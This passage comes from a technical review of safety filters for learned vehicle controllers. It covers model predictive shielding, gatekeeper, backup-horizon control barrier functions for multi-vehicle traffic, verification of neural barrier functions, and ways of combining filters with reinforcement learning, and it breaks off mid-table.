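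*Model predictive shielding* is the simplest to program. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a program that simulates one step with the network's command, then simulates the backup from the resulting state. If the backup reaches the terminal set within N steps without breaking a constraint, the car executes the network's command. Otherwise it executes the backup for that step, and the network regains control when one of its commands passes the check. Computing time grows in proportion to N, and if the check takes too long, the program can safely count it as failed. A second trained network can steer the car into the terminal set, because the simulation tests the manoeuvre each time. Bastani's proof assumes an exact, deterministic model and accurate perception of obstacles.

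In the 40 m example, a shield would let the car hold 20 m/s for three steps, since it can still stop from 38, 36 and 34 m. The fourth step would take it to 32 m, so the shield would command full braking at 6 m/s². The backup CBF would have braked at 4 m/s² from the start.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness of shielding and the backup CBF called "safety evaluation on backup". Both filters judge the network's command by whether the backup would work now or one step from now, even if the network's plan is harmless for the next ten seconds. *Gatekeeper* reduces this problem by varying when it switches to the backup. It simulates the network for some time T_S and the backup after that, and searches for the largest T_S for which the whole path is safe. If it finds a positive T_S, the network keeps control. Shielding is the special case in which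 T_S can only be one step, so Kim and colleagues were able to prove that gatekeeper accepts every command that shielding accepts. They proved nearly the same result for the backup CBF, with an exception for states on the edge of the region where that filter stays inactive.

In the straight-line braking example, gatekeeper does no better than a shield, because waiting only makes the stop harder. Gatekeeper helps when the escape route is blocked now but opens later. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a side pocket, where it could hide as its backup manoeuvre while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly passed through. With shielding or a backup CBF, the robot kept returning to the pocket and never reached its goal, whereas with gatekeeper it hid once and then got through.

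They also simulated a car on a five-lane road, with a conventional lane-following controller and a lane change as the backup. The car's lane was clear, and another vehicle was moving in the adjacent lane. Gatekeeper left the controller alone 100% of the time, shielding 67.5% and the backup CBF 60.8%. Average computing times were 3.6 ms for gatekeeper, 2.6 ms for shielding and 27.9 ms for the backup CBF. These figures come from five trials with one arrangement of obstacles. Panagou, who co-wrote the review, also helped develop gatekeeper.

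The benefit depends on forecasting the controller's behaviour for several seconds. This is easy for a lane follower but hard for a network that reads camera images, because the simulation would have to generate the images too. Kim and colleagues add that gatekeeper behaves much like shielding if the search horizon is too short or the candidate switching times are too far apart.

A fixed backup may also be wrong for the situation, for example if it brakes when the car can no longer stop in time but could still swerve. A *predictive safety filter* chooses a new escape path at each step. The filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) searches for a sequence of N commands that obeys all limits, ends in a terminal safe set, and starts with a command as close as possible to the network's. If no such sequence exists, the filter searches for a shorter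 one that ends when the last successful plan would have ended. If the model is exact, the rest of that plan is a solution, so the car always has a path to follow. A version for uncertain models tightens the constraints and guarantees safety with a chosen probability.

*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) notes that solving such optimisation problems on board can be slow or fail without warning, whereas gatekeeper only simulates the system forwards. Small model errors can also leave a predictive filter without a solution. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, therefore added a second problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution. Its optimal value acts as a discrete-time CBF and brings the state back to where the original problem can be solved. They demonstrated this recovery in numerical examples.

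*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the largest safe set directly. It treats driving as a game between the controller and a disturbance d, such as wind or another driver, that always does its worst. With g(x) as the safety margin, the value of a state is

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

A state has V ≥ 0 only if it is safe now and some command leads to another state with V ≥ 0 whatever the disturbance does. The program computes V backwards in time on a grid. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. V gives the ideal, least restrictive filter. Hsu and colleagues point out that V is itself a valid CBF where it is differentiable, so the filter can project commands there instead of switching abruptly to the best safe one.

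For braking in a straight line without disturbances, full braking is the best available command, so V equals h − v²/(2a) and the fixed backup does as well as any other. The fixed backup compares less favourably when there is an opponent, and Chen and colleagues concede that their backup CBF handles malicious disturbances poorly.

### Braking every vehicle to a standstill

When several cars with safety filters share a road, each car's safety depends on commands the others are choosing at the same moment. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) addresses this with a *backup-horizon CBF* (BH-CBF). In the paper's setting, every vehicle runs the same kind of learned controller and broadcasts its position, speed and route.

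The backup manoeuvre brakes the vehicle as hard as possible to a standstill while steering it back towards the centre of its route. Because braking always ends in a standstill, the designer doesn't have to construct a terminal set or guess a horizon. At 50 km/h, with braking at 6 m/s² and steps of 0.1 s, 26 simulated steps are enough. Along the simulated path, the filter represents vehicles as rectangles and computes the distances between them and from each rectangle to the lane boundaries. Rectangles don't take up extra room in a narrow lane as covering circles do, and the discrete-time condition doesn't require the distances to be differentiable.

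For each constraint, let B(x) be the smallest margin along the simulated path, starting from the next position. The certified set contains the states that are safe now and have B ≥ 0 for every constraint. The filter accepts a command if

B(x_next) ≥ (1 − λ)·B(x)

The proof is by induction:

1. Suppose the current state is in the certified set. If every vehicle carries out the backup, the new prediction is the old one without its first step. Its smallest margin cannot be lower than before, so the backup commands satisfy the condition.
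2. Suppose the vehicles carry out any commands that the filter accepts. Then B(x_next) is at least (1 − λ)·B(x), which is not negative.
3. The next position is safe as well, because B(x) already included it. In the model, a command changes only speed and steering angle during the first step, and the position responds one step later.
4. The next state is therefore in the certified set, and the argument starts again.

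The backup satisfies all constraints together, so lane keeping and collision avoidance never conflict within the certified set. With λ = 1, the condition is the same check that shielding performs. The BH-CBF filter still differs from a shield because it replaces a rejected command with the nearest acceptable one it can find.

### Dividing the margin between two vehicles

The condition for a pair of vehicles depends on both commands, but each vehicle's controller has to compute its command without the other's. An earlier solution gave each vehicle half of the permitted decrease. This split is exact in continuous time but can fail over a finite time step, because it checks each vehicle on the assumption that the other follows its braking path, and both may leave their braking paths at once.

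For each predicted instant, Xu and colleagues fix a direction along the shortest line between the rectangles the two vehicles would occupy if both braked. The filter calculates how much of that gap the vehicles may close and gives each vehicle a share. No corner of a vehicle may move towards the other vehicle by more than its share allows. The shares add up to one, so together the vehicles never close more of the gap than allowed, even if they turn.

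The proof holds for any shares that add up to one, so the designer can choose them for efficiency. Xu and colleagues give the approaching vehicle a larger share. If one car of normal length follows 20 m behind another, measured between their centres, it receives 84%. Suppose the braking paths leave 3 m at their closest point and λ is 0.5. The pair may then use up 1.5 m there, with about 1.3 m for the rear car and 0.2 m for the front car. An equal split would give the front car 0.75 m, which it can hardly use.

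Deciding separately has a cost. The filters reject some combinations in which one vehicle takes more than its share and the other takes less.

### Checking the answer exactly

Because vehicles turn and have corners, the constraints are not linear in the commands, and an ordinary QP can only approximate them. The filter therefore uses the QP only to suggest a command:

1. It replaces the constraints with straight-line approximations and adds slack so that the QP is unlikely to fail.
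2. It tests the suggested command against the exact constraints, without slack and with a tolerance of 0.4 mm.
3. If the test fails, it adds approximations of the violated constraints at the suggested command and solves the QP again, up to three times.
4. If no suggestion passes, the vehicle brakes along its route. That command always passes.

The slack does not weaken the guarantee here, because it affects only the suggestion, and the final test decides what the vehicle does.

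The guarantee covers a mathematical model without tyre forces, and only at the sampling instants. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m between samples. Every vehicle must start in a state from which the joint backup works, run the filter, and receive the other vehicles' data reliably and without delay. The tests required clearances of 2 cm from the lane boundary and 10 cm from other vehicles, which would leave almost no margin for errors in measured position. The guarantee doesn't cover pedestrians, or human drivers who don't brake as the prediction assumes.

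### Sixty runs with each filter

Xu and colleagues simulated a roundabout with 16 vehicles and an intersection with 12, both copied from real roads in Aachen. They deliberately chose ten unsafe learned controllers from an early stage of training. Each controller drove three one-minute runs on the map it was trained on and three on the other map, for a total of 60 runs per filter. All filters received commands from the same networks and used the same full-braking fallback. In the table, an agent-step is one decision by one vehicle.

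| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that left the certified set | Fallbacks per 1,000 agent-steps | Computing time per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | – |
| Five one-step filters | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 each | – | 4.7 to 15.8 ms |
| Standard backup CBF | 0 | 14 | 3.3 | 15.5 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 12.3 ms |
| BH-CBF, one optimisation for all vehicles | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 80.6 ms |
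| BH-CBF, one optimisation per vehicle | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 12.6 ms |

Every collision with a one-step filter followed a step at which its QP had no solution. Two further variants show that the short horizon caused these collisions, not crude geometry. A filter with exact rectangles and a one-step condition had 0.61 collisions per km. A filter with rounded vehicle shapes and the full braking simulation had none, although it fell back to braking twice as often as BH-CBF.

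The standard backup CBF did not crash either, but in 14 runs it reached states from which the simulated backup would have broken a safety margin. A variant that used the equal split but otherwise matched BH-CBF left the certified set in four runs. Across both controllers, the worst violation would have been more than a metre. A test that counts only collisions would miss these lapses, but an engineer can find them by logging B, since a negative value means that the guarantee no longer holds.

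Shielding was as safe as BH-CBF and moved almost as much traffic, with 1.18 vehicles per second reaching their exits compared with 1.20. But it gave a rougher ride, because it switched a vehicle to full braking about once in every 15 decisions, 20 times as often as BH-CBF. BH-CBF avoided all collisions at λ values from 0.1 to 1, and only λ = 0.1 noticeably reduced traffic flow.

The 12.6 ms fits easily into a 100 ms step if each vehicle has its own computer. A single joint optimisation took more than 100 ms with 20 or more vehicles, whereas separate optimisations averaged 8 ms with 50, because each vehicle considers only those it could reach before both have stopped. Xu and colleagues tuned the competing filters themselves, so the clear contrast between one-step and backup-based filters is better evidence than the small differences in speed.

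### Training with the braking simulation

Because a filter corrects a network's commands without improving the network, Xu and colleagues also used B as a training signal. In the first stage of training they ran no filter, but lowered the reward whenever a command would reduce B by more than the condition allows. Without a filter, the finished networks collided 0.05 times per km on the training map, compared with 0.71 for networks trained with a one-step barrier reward and 0.86 for those trained with a common reward based on time to collision. On the unfamiliar map, the rate for the B-based reward rose to 0.59, so the better training did not remove the need for a filter.

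In another experiment, the ten unsafe networks continued training with the filter switched on. The vehicles executed the corrected commands, and the networks lost reward in proportion to the size of each correction. Without this penalty, a network could keep relying on the corrections. No collisions occurred during this training, compared with 2.29 per km when the networks learned with the time-to-collision reward and no filter.

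Xu and colleagues then switched the filter off and tested the networks in eight-minute drives. The networks' collision rate had fallen from 0.89 to 0.04 per km. Traffic flow had risen from 0.86 to 1.02 vehicles per second, so the vehicles were not avoiding collisions by standing still. When the filter was switched back on, it changed 6.1% of the networks' commands instead of 13.7%. Training with a shield also reduced the collision rate to 0.04 per km, so the network can learn as much from abrupt corrections as from gentle ones.

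### Against recorded human drivers

For the last comparison, Xu and colleagues used drone recordings of the same roundabout. They selected 112 periods with only cars and vans on the road, which contained 1,264 vehicles and 115 km of driving. In simulation, they replaced every human driver with a filtered network, keeping each vehicle's entry time, entry speed and route the same.

| | Human drivers | Filtered networks |
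| --- | --- | --- |
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Vehicles that stopped before entering | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Median jerk | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

No simulated vehicle collided or touched a lane boundary, but 115 km is far too short to estimate a crash rate. Jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a rough ride) was about four times as high as with human drivers because neither the reward nor the filter penalised it.

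About 90% of the time saved came from the approach to the roundabout. Human drivers pulled out ahead of a circulating car half the time when it was 3.9 s away, while the networks did so when it was 1.4 s away. The networks knew the other cars' routes from the broadcasts and could count on those cars to brake. In one case, a car entered so close in front of another that the circulating car had to slow from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. The filter permitted this because its constraints cover distances but not right of way.

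## Learning the barrier from data and checking it

Stopping-distance formulas and simulated backup manoeuvres handle some cases poorly. Near the limit of grip, tyre force stops growing with slip and then falls, so no simple formula describes the states from which a skidding car can recover. A simulated backup certifies only the states that one manoeuvre can save. *Sum-of-squares* programming can search for a barrier automatically by rewriting inequalities as sums of squared polynomials, but it needs polynomial dynamics and scales poorly, as Wang notes in *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Grid-based reachability is impractical for five cars with four state variables each, because it would need a twenty-dimensional grid.

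Researchers therefore train a neural network to serve as h. This *neural CBF* is part of the filter, separate from the learned controller that the filter corrects. Its safe set can take almost any shape, so it can cover more of the recoverable states than an ellipse can. However, the designer no longer has a readable formula, and training produces only a candidate CBF, which someone still has to check.

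### The training losses

Training adjusts the network to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network violates the requirements at a set of sample states. The usual loss is the sum of three penalties, in which [r]⁺ means r if r is positive and zero otherwise, and m is a small margin.

- [m − h(x)]⁺ at safe samples pushes h above zero.
- [m + h(x)]⁺ at unsafe samples pushes h below zero.
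- [−(L_f h + max over u of L_g h u + γh)]⁺ penalises states where even the best allowed command breaks the barrier condition.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) use smoothed versions of these penalties in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. They first train on the labels alone, then phase in the barrier condition.

If the designer labels a state safe although the car can no longer stop in time, no network can bring all the penalties to zero. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) simulates the current controller, for 32 steps in most of its tests, and labels a state safe only if the whole run avoids collisions. It leaves a state unlabelled if a collision comes later in the run. More vehicles collided when the labels came from only four simulated steps.

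Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, instead train h to solve

min{ρ(x) − h(x), max over u of [L_f h + L_g h u] + γh(x)} = 0

where ρ(x) is the distance to the edge of the constraint set. At every state, either h equals that distance or the best command only just meets the barrier condition. This pushes h towards the largest safe set, not just any valid one.

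### Between the samples

A loss of zero means that the conditions hold at the samples. Wang and colleagues point out that the barrier condition may still fail almost everywhere between them. A bound on how fast the condition can change extends the guarantee to the points between samples.

Let q(x) be the left-hand side of the barrier condition under the best allowed command. The filter needs q ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. Suppose the only state variable is the closing speed, from 0 to 20 m/s, and q changes by at most 4 for each m/s, a bound called the *Lipschitz constant*, L. Twenty samples are spaced 1 m/s apart, each in the middle of its own interval, and the lowest sampled value of q is 0.5. The loss is zero because every sample satisfies the condition, but some speeds lie 0.5 m/s from the nearest sample, and there q could be as low as 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = −1.5.

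To rule this out, the spacing s must satisfy L·s/2 ≤ 0.5, which gives s = 0.25 m/s and 80 samples. If q is at least 0.5 at all 80 samples, the condition holds over the whole range.

With n variables, the corner of a grid cell is (s/2)√n from its centre, so the spacing has to shrink as well. For the same L, margin and range in every variable, the grid grows as follows:

| State variables | Samples needed |
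| --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 |
| 2 | 13,000 |
| 3 | 2.7 million |
| 4 | 655 million |
| 6 | 57 trillion |

The designer also has to prove the value of L. Multiplying the norms of the network's weight matrices gives an easy bound on the slope of h, but this bound is usually far too large. Because q contains the gradient of h, L must also account for how fast that gradient changes. With four variables, doubling L multiplies the number of grid points by 16.

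### Bounding a whole region at once

*Bound propagation* replaces the single worst-case slope with bounds fitted to a small region, for example all gaps from 30 to 32 m and speeds from 18 to 19 m/s:

1. For each neuron, the program computes the range of inputs it can receive from that region and encloses its curve between two straight lines.
2. Substituting these lines layer by layer gives two linear functions of the state, with h between them everywhere in the region.
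3. The program bounds the gradient of h in a similar way. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of terms from each layer, and products are not linear. But if a ≥ a_L and b ≥ b_L, then (a − a_L)(b − b_L) ≥ 0, so ab ≥ a_L·b + a·b_L − a_L·b_L. This is a *McCormick relaxation*, and its right-hand side is linear in a and b.
4. Adding linear bounds on the vehicle model gives a linear lower bound on q. A linear function is smallest at a corner of the region, so the program only has to check the corners.

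If the lower bound is nonnegative, the condition holds at every state in the region. If an upper bound shows that q is negative at a state where h is positive, the program has found a counterexample. Otherwise the bounds are too loose, and the program splits the region and tries again. This is *branch and bound*, which *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) had already used for neural barriers without a control input. The program does most of its work near states where h or q is close to zero.

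An older approach gives the network and the vehicle model to an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for a state violating the conditions or proves that none exists. Vertovec and colleagues compared their bound propagation method with the solver dReal on identical networks. For two networks with two layers of 64 neurons each, bound propagation took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. On a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, bound propagation finished verification in 145 seconds and dReal timed out.

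None of the six benchmarks has more than four state variables, yet the slowest took 36 minutes and required about three million regions. Only two have a control input, and none models a road vehicle.

A check also covers only the region the designer specifies. In the benchmark with a pole balanced on a cart, the region ends at a pole angle of 30°, but whether a state counts as unsafe depends only on the cart's position. The conditions allow h to be positive at 30°, where the pole can fall further and enter states the check did not cover. For a car, the designer would have to make h negative near the top speed checked, or prove that the car cannot exceed that speed.

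### Checking during training

Wang and colleagues at TU Delft run branch and bound inside the training loop. Every 20 passes through the data, their program splits the state space into boxes, down to a minimum size, and adds the centres of the unresolved boxes to the training data. Some of these points are false alarms caused by loose bounds, but adding them does no harm.

They tested this on a pendulum with two state variables and a network of 36 neurons. After 200 passes without the verifier, the barrier condition still failed in places. With the verifier switched on, training ended with a certified barrier after 240. They then tested each method on a grid of a million states:

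| Method | Total time | States violating the condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reachability on a fine grid | 104 s | 0.0064% |
| Neural barrier without verification | 585 s | 0.0013% |
| Neural barrier with an SMT solver | 5,312 s, unfinished | 0.77% |
| Neural barrier with branch and bound | 1,214 s | 0 |

The unverified network failed at only about 13 of the million states, so a test of a few thousand random states would probably have missed the problem. One branch-and-bound check took 16 seconds. In the paper's plot, the certified set is clearly larger than the unverified network's set and somewhat smaller than the set from grid reachability.

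Wang and colleagues also trained a barrier with two layers of 256 neurons for a robot with four state variables. The barrier prevented all collisions when used as a filter during reinforcement learning, but the robot ended up with a lower reward because the safe set was smaller than necessary. They report no verification time for this network and note that time and memory grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

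### Scoring the command as well as the state

In discrete time, the filter has to evaluate h at the next state, h(f_d(x, u)). If h is a network, finding the nearest safe command becomes a hard optimisation at every step. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, instead learn a function H(x, u) that predicts the next margin directly from the state and the command. They can then choose a convenient form for it:

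H(x, u) = a(x) + b(x)u − uᵀC(x)u

Networks compute a, b and C from the state, with C built so that uᵀC(x)u is never negative. The accepted commands then form a single convex region, and a solver can find the nearest one quickly. But restricting the prediction to a quadratic in u can make it less accurate.

The guarantee allows for a learning error of up to e. It requires the true barrier to have a reserve c, meaning that from every state in the safe set, some command makes the next margin at least c.

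1. For that command, the learned H is at least c − e.
2. The filter accepts a command only if H ≥ c − e, so it always has at least one to choose from.
3. Any accepted command has a true next margin of at least c − 2e, which is nonnegative if e ≤ c/2.

The learning error must therefore be at most half the reserve, both at the samples and between them. To check this, He and colleagues suggest either a statistical estimate or a Lipschitz bound, though the Lipschitz bound again requires the growing grid.

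He and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum between elastic walls, with a reserve of 0.05. They computed the training targets with a seven-step optimisation that started from a small elliptical safe set and enlarged it. The ellipse covers about 35% of the allowed states without a reserve and 11% with one, so allowing for learning errors makes the starting set smaller. In a version where H was an unrestricted network, a few runs still left the safe set. They attribute this mainly to the solver, which did not always find the best command.

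### One barrier for any number of vehicles

When many vehicles share a space, a separate barrier for each pair can leave a vehicle with no command that satisfies all of them. Zhang and colleagues train one *graph control barrier function* that every vehicle uses. A graph neural network processes each neighbour with the same weights and combines the results, so the number of neighbours can vary. A neighbour's influence falls to zero at the sensing radius, which keeps the barrier value h from jumping when a vehicle comes into range.

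They prove that such a barrier keeps any number of vehicles safe if it meets the barrier condition for each one. But they did not verify that their trained network meets this condition, and they call such verification "difficult, if not impossible". The method therefore has no certified set, and the evidence for its safety comes from tests.

The system was trained for three hours with eight vehicles, then tested with up to 1,024. In the crowded tests, more than 80% of the vehicles avoided collisions, so up to about 200 of 1,024 could have collided. With more space, simpler dynamics and 128 obstacles, over 98% reached their goals safely. Six real drones exchanged positions 32 times without a collision. In dense traffic, more vehicles blocked one another and never arrived. All the vehicles ran the same trained controller, so these results do not carry over to traffic with human drivers.

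### Correcting a learned filter during the drive

If nobody can verify a network in advance, the filter can at least measure its errors while the vehicle is driving. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does this for a filter that works from camera images and uses a learned Hamilton–Jacobi value rather than a CBF. *Conformal inference* uses past prediction errors to set an error margin for the next prediction. The adaptive version does not assume that the order of the data is irrelevant, an assumption that would be false for driving data.

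Leaving out a discount factor, and with the settings from their simulated car, the algorithm works like this:

1. A network predicts the safety value Q that would follow from the nominal command.
2. If Q minus the current reserve is at least a small threshold, the car executes the command. Otherwise a learned safe controller takes over.
3. One step later, the filter computes the safety value again from the new state. The *score* is the amount by which the prediction was too optimistic, or zero if it was not.
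4. If the score exceeds the reserve, the step counts as a miss. A miss lowers a working error rate r by 0.04, and any other step raises it by 0.01.
5. The new reserve is the value that a fraction 1 − r of past scores do not exceed. It becomes infinite when r is close to zero, which forces a switch to the safe controller.

One miss cancels four good steps, so in the long run about one step in five is a miss. If r starts at 0.2, then by the theorem the share of misses over T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T. A one-minute drive at ten decisions per second has 600 steps, so the bound allows up to 137 misses. It also allows all of the first 21 steps to be misses.

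The theorem also allows misses to cluster. Suppose the first 80 predictions all have a score of zero, which raises r to 1. If the network then becomes too optimistic by a constant amount, 20 misses occur in a row before the reserve rises above zero. At ten decisions per second, they last two seconds, which is long enough for the vehicle to hit something.

A miss is an error in the learned safety value, not a collision. The same network produces both the prediction and the later correction. If the image-processing system fails to detect a cyclist, the two values can still agree, and the filter then records no error. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft and do not certify the learned safe controller.

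The method still reduced unsafe steps in simulation. With random steering disturbances, the car spent an average of 1.7 steps per run below the safety threshold with the adaptive filter, 4.8 with a fixed-threshold filter, and 19.9 without a filter. In a harder task with movable obstacles, unsafe steps per thousand fell from 140 with the fixed threshold to 36 with the adaptive one. The car reached about 1.2 goals per run with either filter, compared with 5.9 without one. The learned safety value also determined which steps counted as unsafe, so these figures are not collision rates.

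## Connecting the filter to a neural controller, in training and on the road

An engineer can add a barrier filter after a trained network, also run the filter during training, include the barrier condition in the reward, or build the filter into the network as its last layer. The choice determines which command the car executes, what the learning algorithm learns from, and whether there is any safety guarantee.

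| Placement | Command the car executes | What the learning algorithm receives | Source of the guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter added after training | the corrected one | nothing from the filter | the filter |
| Filter active during training | the corrected one | rewards that follow from corrected commands | the filter, during training too |
| Barrier-based reward | the network's own | a penalty for breaking the barrier condition | none |
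| Barrier layer in the network | the layer's output | the error of that output, traced back through the layer | the layer, if it receives the true state |

The first option is the easiest to justify, because the safety proof does not depend on the network. But the network was trained without the filter's corrections. In the running example, it keeps outputting +1 m/s² while the filter applies −0.56 m/s², and it may steer the vehicle into places where the filter can only stop it. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates a point robot that heads for a gap between two obstacles. When the filter was added after training, it intervened too late and the robot got stuck. A network trained with the barrier constraints built in avoided the gap.

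### Keeping the filter on during training

A network that learns by trial and error will also try actions that cause crashes. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses a barrier filter from the first training step. The filter starts with a crude vehicle model and learns what the model leaves out from driving data. It does this with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives an estimate and an error band for each state. The discrete-time barrier condition must hold for the worst value inside the band.

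The QP also contains a slack variable, with a penalty factor as large as 10¹², for states where the actuators cannot meet the condition. If the filter never needs slack, the car stays in the safe set with a chosen probability. If it needs up to ε per step, h can fall to −ε/λ, so with λ = 0.1, a slack of 10 cm per step could let h fall to −1 m. The paper's example of a 95% band, two standard deviations wide on each side, applies to a single prediction. A guarantee for a whole drive requires a wider band that contains the true dynamics at every step.

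Cheng and colleagues also changed where each round of learning starts. Suppose the network outputs a command that would drive the car into an obstacle, and the filter steers around it. Ordinary training would then use small variations of that command, most of which would still lead into the obstacle. Their algorithm adds the earlier corrections to the network's output, so the next round starts from the command the car executed. Recomputing them would require storing every earlier version of the network, so a second network approximates the sum of the corrections. The approximation does not affect safety, because the QP still checks the total command.

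Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chain of five cars in congested traffic, where the fourth car learned to save fuel. The car's model left out drag and described the neighbouring drivers inaccurately. With the filter, no gap fell below the required 2 m during training. Without it, almost every trial had collisions, even late in training. One of the two learning algorithms never found a good driving style, but its car still stayed safe. In a separate pendulum task, the filter had stopped correcting the controller by the last round. Both tasks started from a safe set that the designers knew to be valid, which Cheng and colleagues call a significant assumption.

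### Why the learning signal goes flat

In the running example, the filter lowers every proposed acceleration above −0.56 m/s² to −0.56. Proposals of 0, +1 and +2 therefore produce the same motion and the same reward, which gives the learning algorithm no basis for ranking them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*.

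The short formula for a single constraint shows the effect exactly. When the filter is correcting, the derivative of the output with respect to the nominal command is

I − (L_g h)ᵀ(L_g h)/‖L_g h‖²

where I is the identity matrix. With acceleration as the only command, this is 1 − 1 = 0. With acceleration and steering, the slope disappears at right angles to the constraint line and survives along it. At a corner where two constraints meet, nothing is left.

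How much this harms training depends on how the designer treats the filter. The designer can count it as part of the environment. Many algorithms train a *critic*, a second network that predicts the long-term reward of a proposal. With the filter in the environment, the critic's predictions should be flat over some region of proposals, but a real critic is imperfect, so some slope usually remains. The designer can instead differentiate through the filter as the last step of the controller, which makes the slope in that region exactly zero.

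Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether training differentiates through the filter or treats it as part of the environment. The training updates are also identical for algorithms that sample commands from a learned distribution and whose critic scores only states. The two approaches differ for deterministic controllers. In tests on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a navigation task, some runs that differentiated through the filter never converged, while none of the runs that treated it as part of the environment failed this way.

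A flat training signal also leads the network to rely on the filter. In one simulated quadrotor example, the network's proposals settled outside the safe set because nothing in training pushed them back in. Such a network may drive acceptably while the filter corrects it, but it is unreliable when the filter's model is wrong, as it can be on an icy road. A test team can find the problem by logging the size of the corrections or by switching the filter off in simulation.

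The most common remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to the squared correction. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 2.42 for the proposal of +1 m/s² and 0.31 for a proposal of 0, so the algorithm again has a gradient to follow. The roundabout networks of Xu and colleagues, trained with this kind of penalty, rarely collided once the filter was off. In Markgraf's pendulum task, however, larger weights made the result considerably worse.

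A designer who differentiates through the filter can add the squared correction to the training loss instead. This loss covers only the present correction and can move a proposal only to the edge of the permitted range. Markgraf and colleagues propose a *penalty critic*, which predicts the sum of future corrections and can also move proposals into the interior. The critic did better in tasks such as balancing, where acting safely also helps with the task, while the squared loss did better in navigation, where the shortest path runs right past the obstacles. With one of these remedies, differentiating through the filter matched or beat the penalised environment version, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

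Another option is to change how the filter maps proposals to commands. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that projection can leave the optimisation stuck indefinitely. It compares projection with a *ray mask*, which compresses the range of proposals into the permitted range instead of cutting it off at the edge. Different proposals then give different commands, but the ray mask also alters proposals that were already safe.

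### Turning the barrier into a reward

The barrier condition can give the learning algorithm a signal seconds before a crash, which a penalty for crashes cannot. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, insert the network's command into the condition and penalise any shortfall below zero in proportion to its size, up to a maximum penalty of 1. In the running example, the left-hand side of the condition is −2.8 m/s for a proposal of +1 m/s², −1 m/s for 0 m/s², and 0 m/s for −0.56 m/s². If the penalty reaches its maximum at a shortfall of 4 m/s, the penalties for these proposals are 0.7, 0.25 and 0.

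The car executes the network's own command, so this method does not guarantee safety. The network can also learn to violate a constraint when the reward for progress outweighs the penalty. Xu and Alrifaee average the penalty over all other vehicles and then over three kinds of constraint. With eleven other vehicles, the worst possible violation involving one of them brings a penalty of about 0.03 per step, while driving forwards at full speed brings a reward of up to 0.1.

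They trained connected vehicles, which broadcast their states to one another, at a simulated four-way intersection. The comparison used two common rewards, one based on distance and one on time to collision. The score for a one-minute test added one point for each vehicle that reached its exit and subtracted one point for each collision and a small amount for discomfort.

| Safety reward | Mean score over all settings | Best score | Filter activation for the best network |
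| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barrier condition | 7.2 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The last column measures how much a barrier filter would have corrected the network's commands, although none of the corrections took effect. This number is worth reporting for any learned controller because it gives an early indication of how much the controller relies on the filter.

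A carefully tuned time-to-collision reward performs nearly as well as the barrier reward, so the barrier reward's main advantage is that it is easier to tune. It has one safety parameter and scored well at every value tested, while the other two rewards have two parameters each, and many combinations of them scored poorly. The averages depend on which ranges Xu and Alrifaee chose to test, and the vehicles were small models with a 16 cm wheelbase and a top speed of 1 m/s.

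A barrier reward requires no extra optimisation on the road, and it trains the network to produce actions that need fewer corrections. A designer can still add a filter to the trained network, and must do so if the car needs a safety guarantee.

### A barrier layer inside the network

*BarrierNet* (2021) moved the quadratic program into the network as a trainable last layer and tested it on traffic merging and robot navigation. The earlier layers supply a reference command and the decay rates, and the last layer solves the quadratic program. Training adjusts the whole network together by differentiating through the solution. The network can therefore learn to brake early in one situation and late in another, whereas an ordinary filter has one fixed decay rate.

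Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, connected such a layer to a camera. Their system works in four steps:

1. A network estimates the car's speed, its steering angle, its position and heading in the lane, and the position of an obstacle from the image.
2. The rates of change of speed and steering angle become the reference command.
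3. The network also outputs the decay rates, which must vary smoothly because a changing rate enters the second-order barrier condition.
4. The barrier layer computes the final acceleration and steering rate.

The designer has to fix the number of barrier constraints in advance, but the number of obstacles on a road varies. Xiao and colleagues suggest reserving one disk per possible obstacle and moving unused disks to the roadside, where they help keep the car in its lane.

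The network learned to imitate a predictive controller that had access to the true state, using about 400,000 images generated from some two hours of real driving. In closed-loop simulation, the results were as follows:

| Controller | Crash rate | Mean minimum clearance |
| --- | --- | --- |
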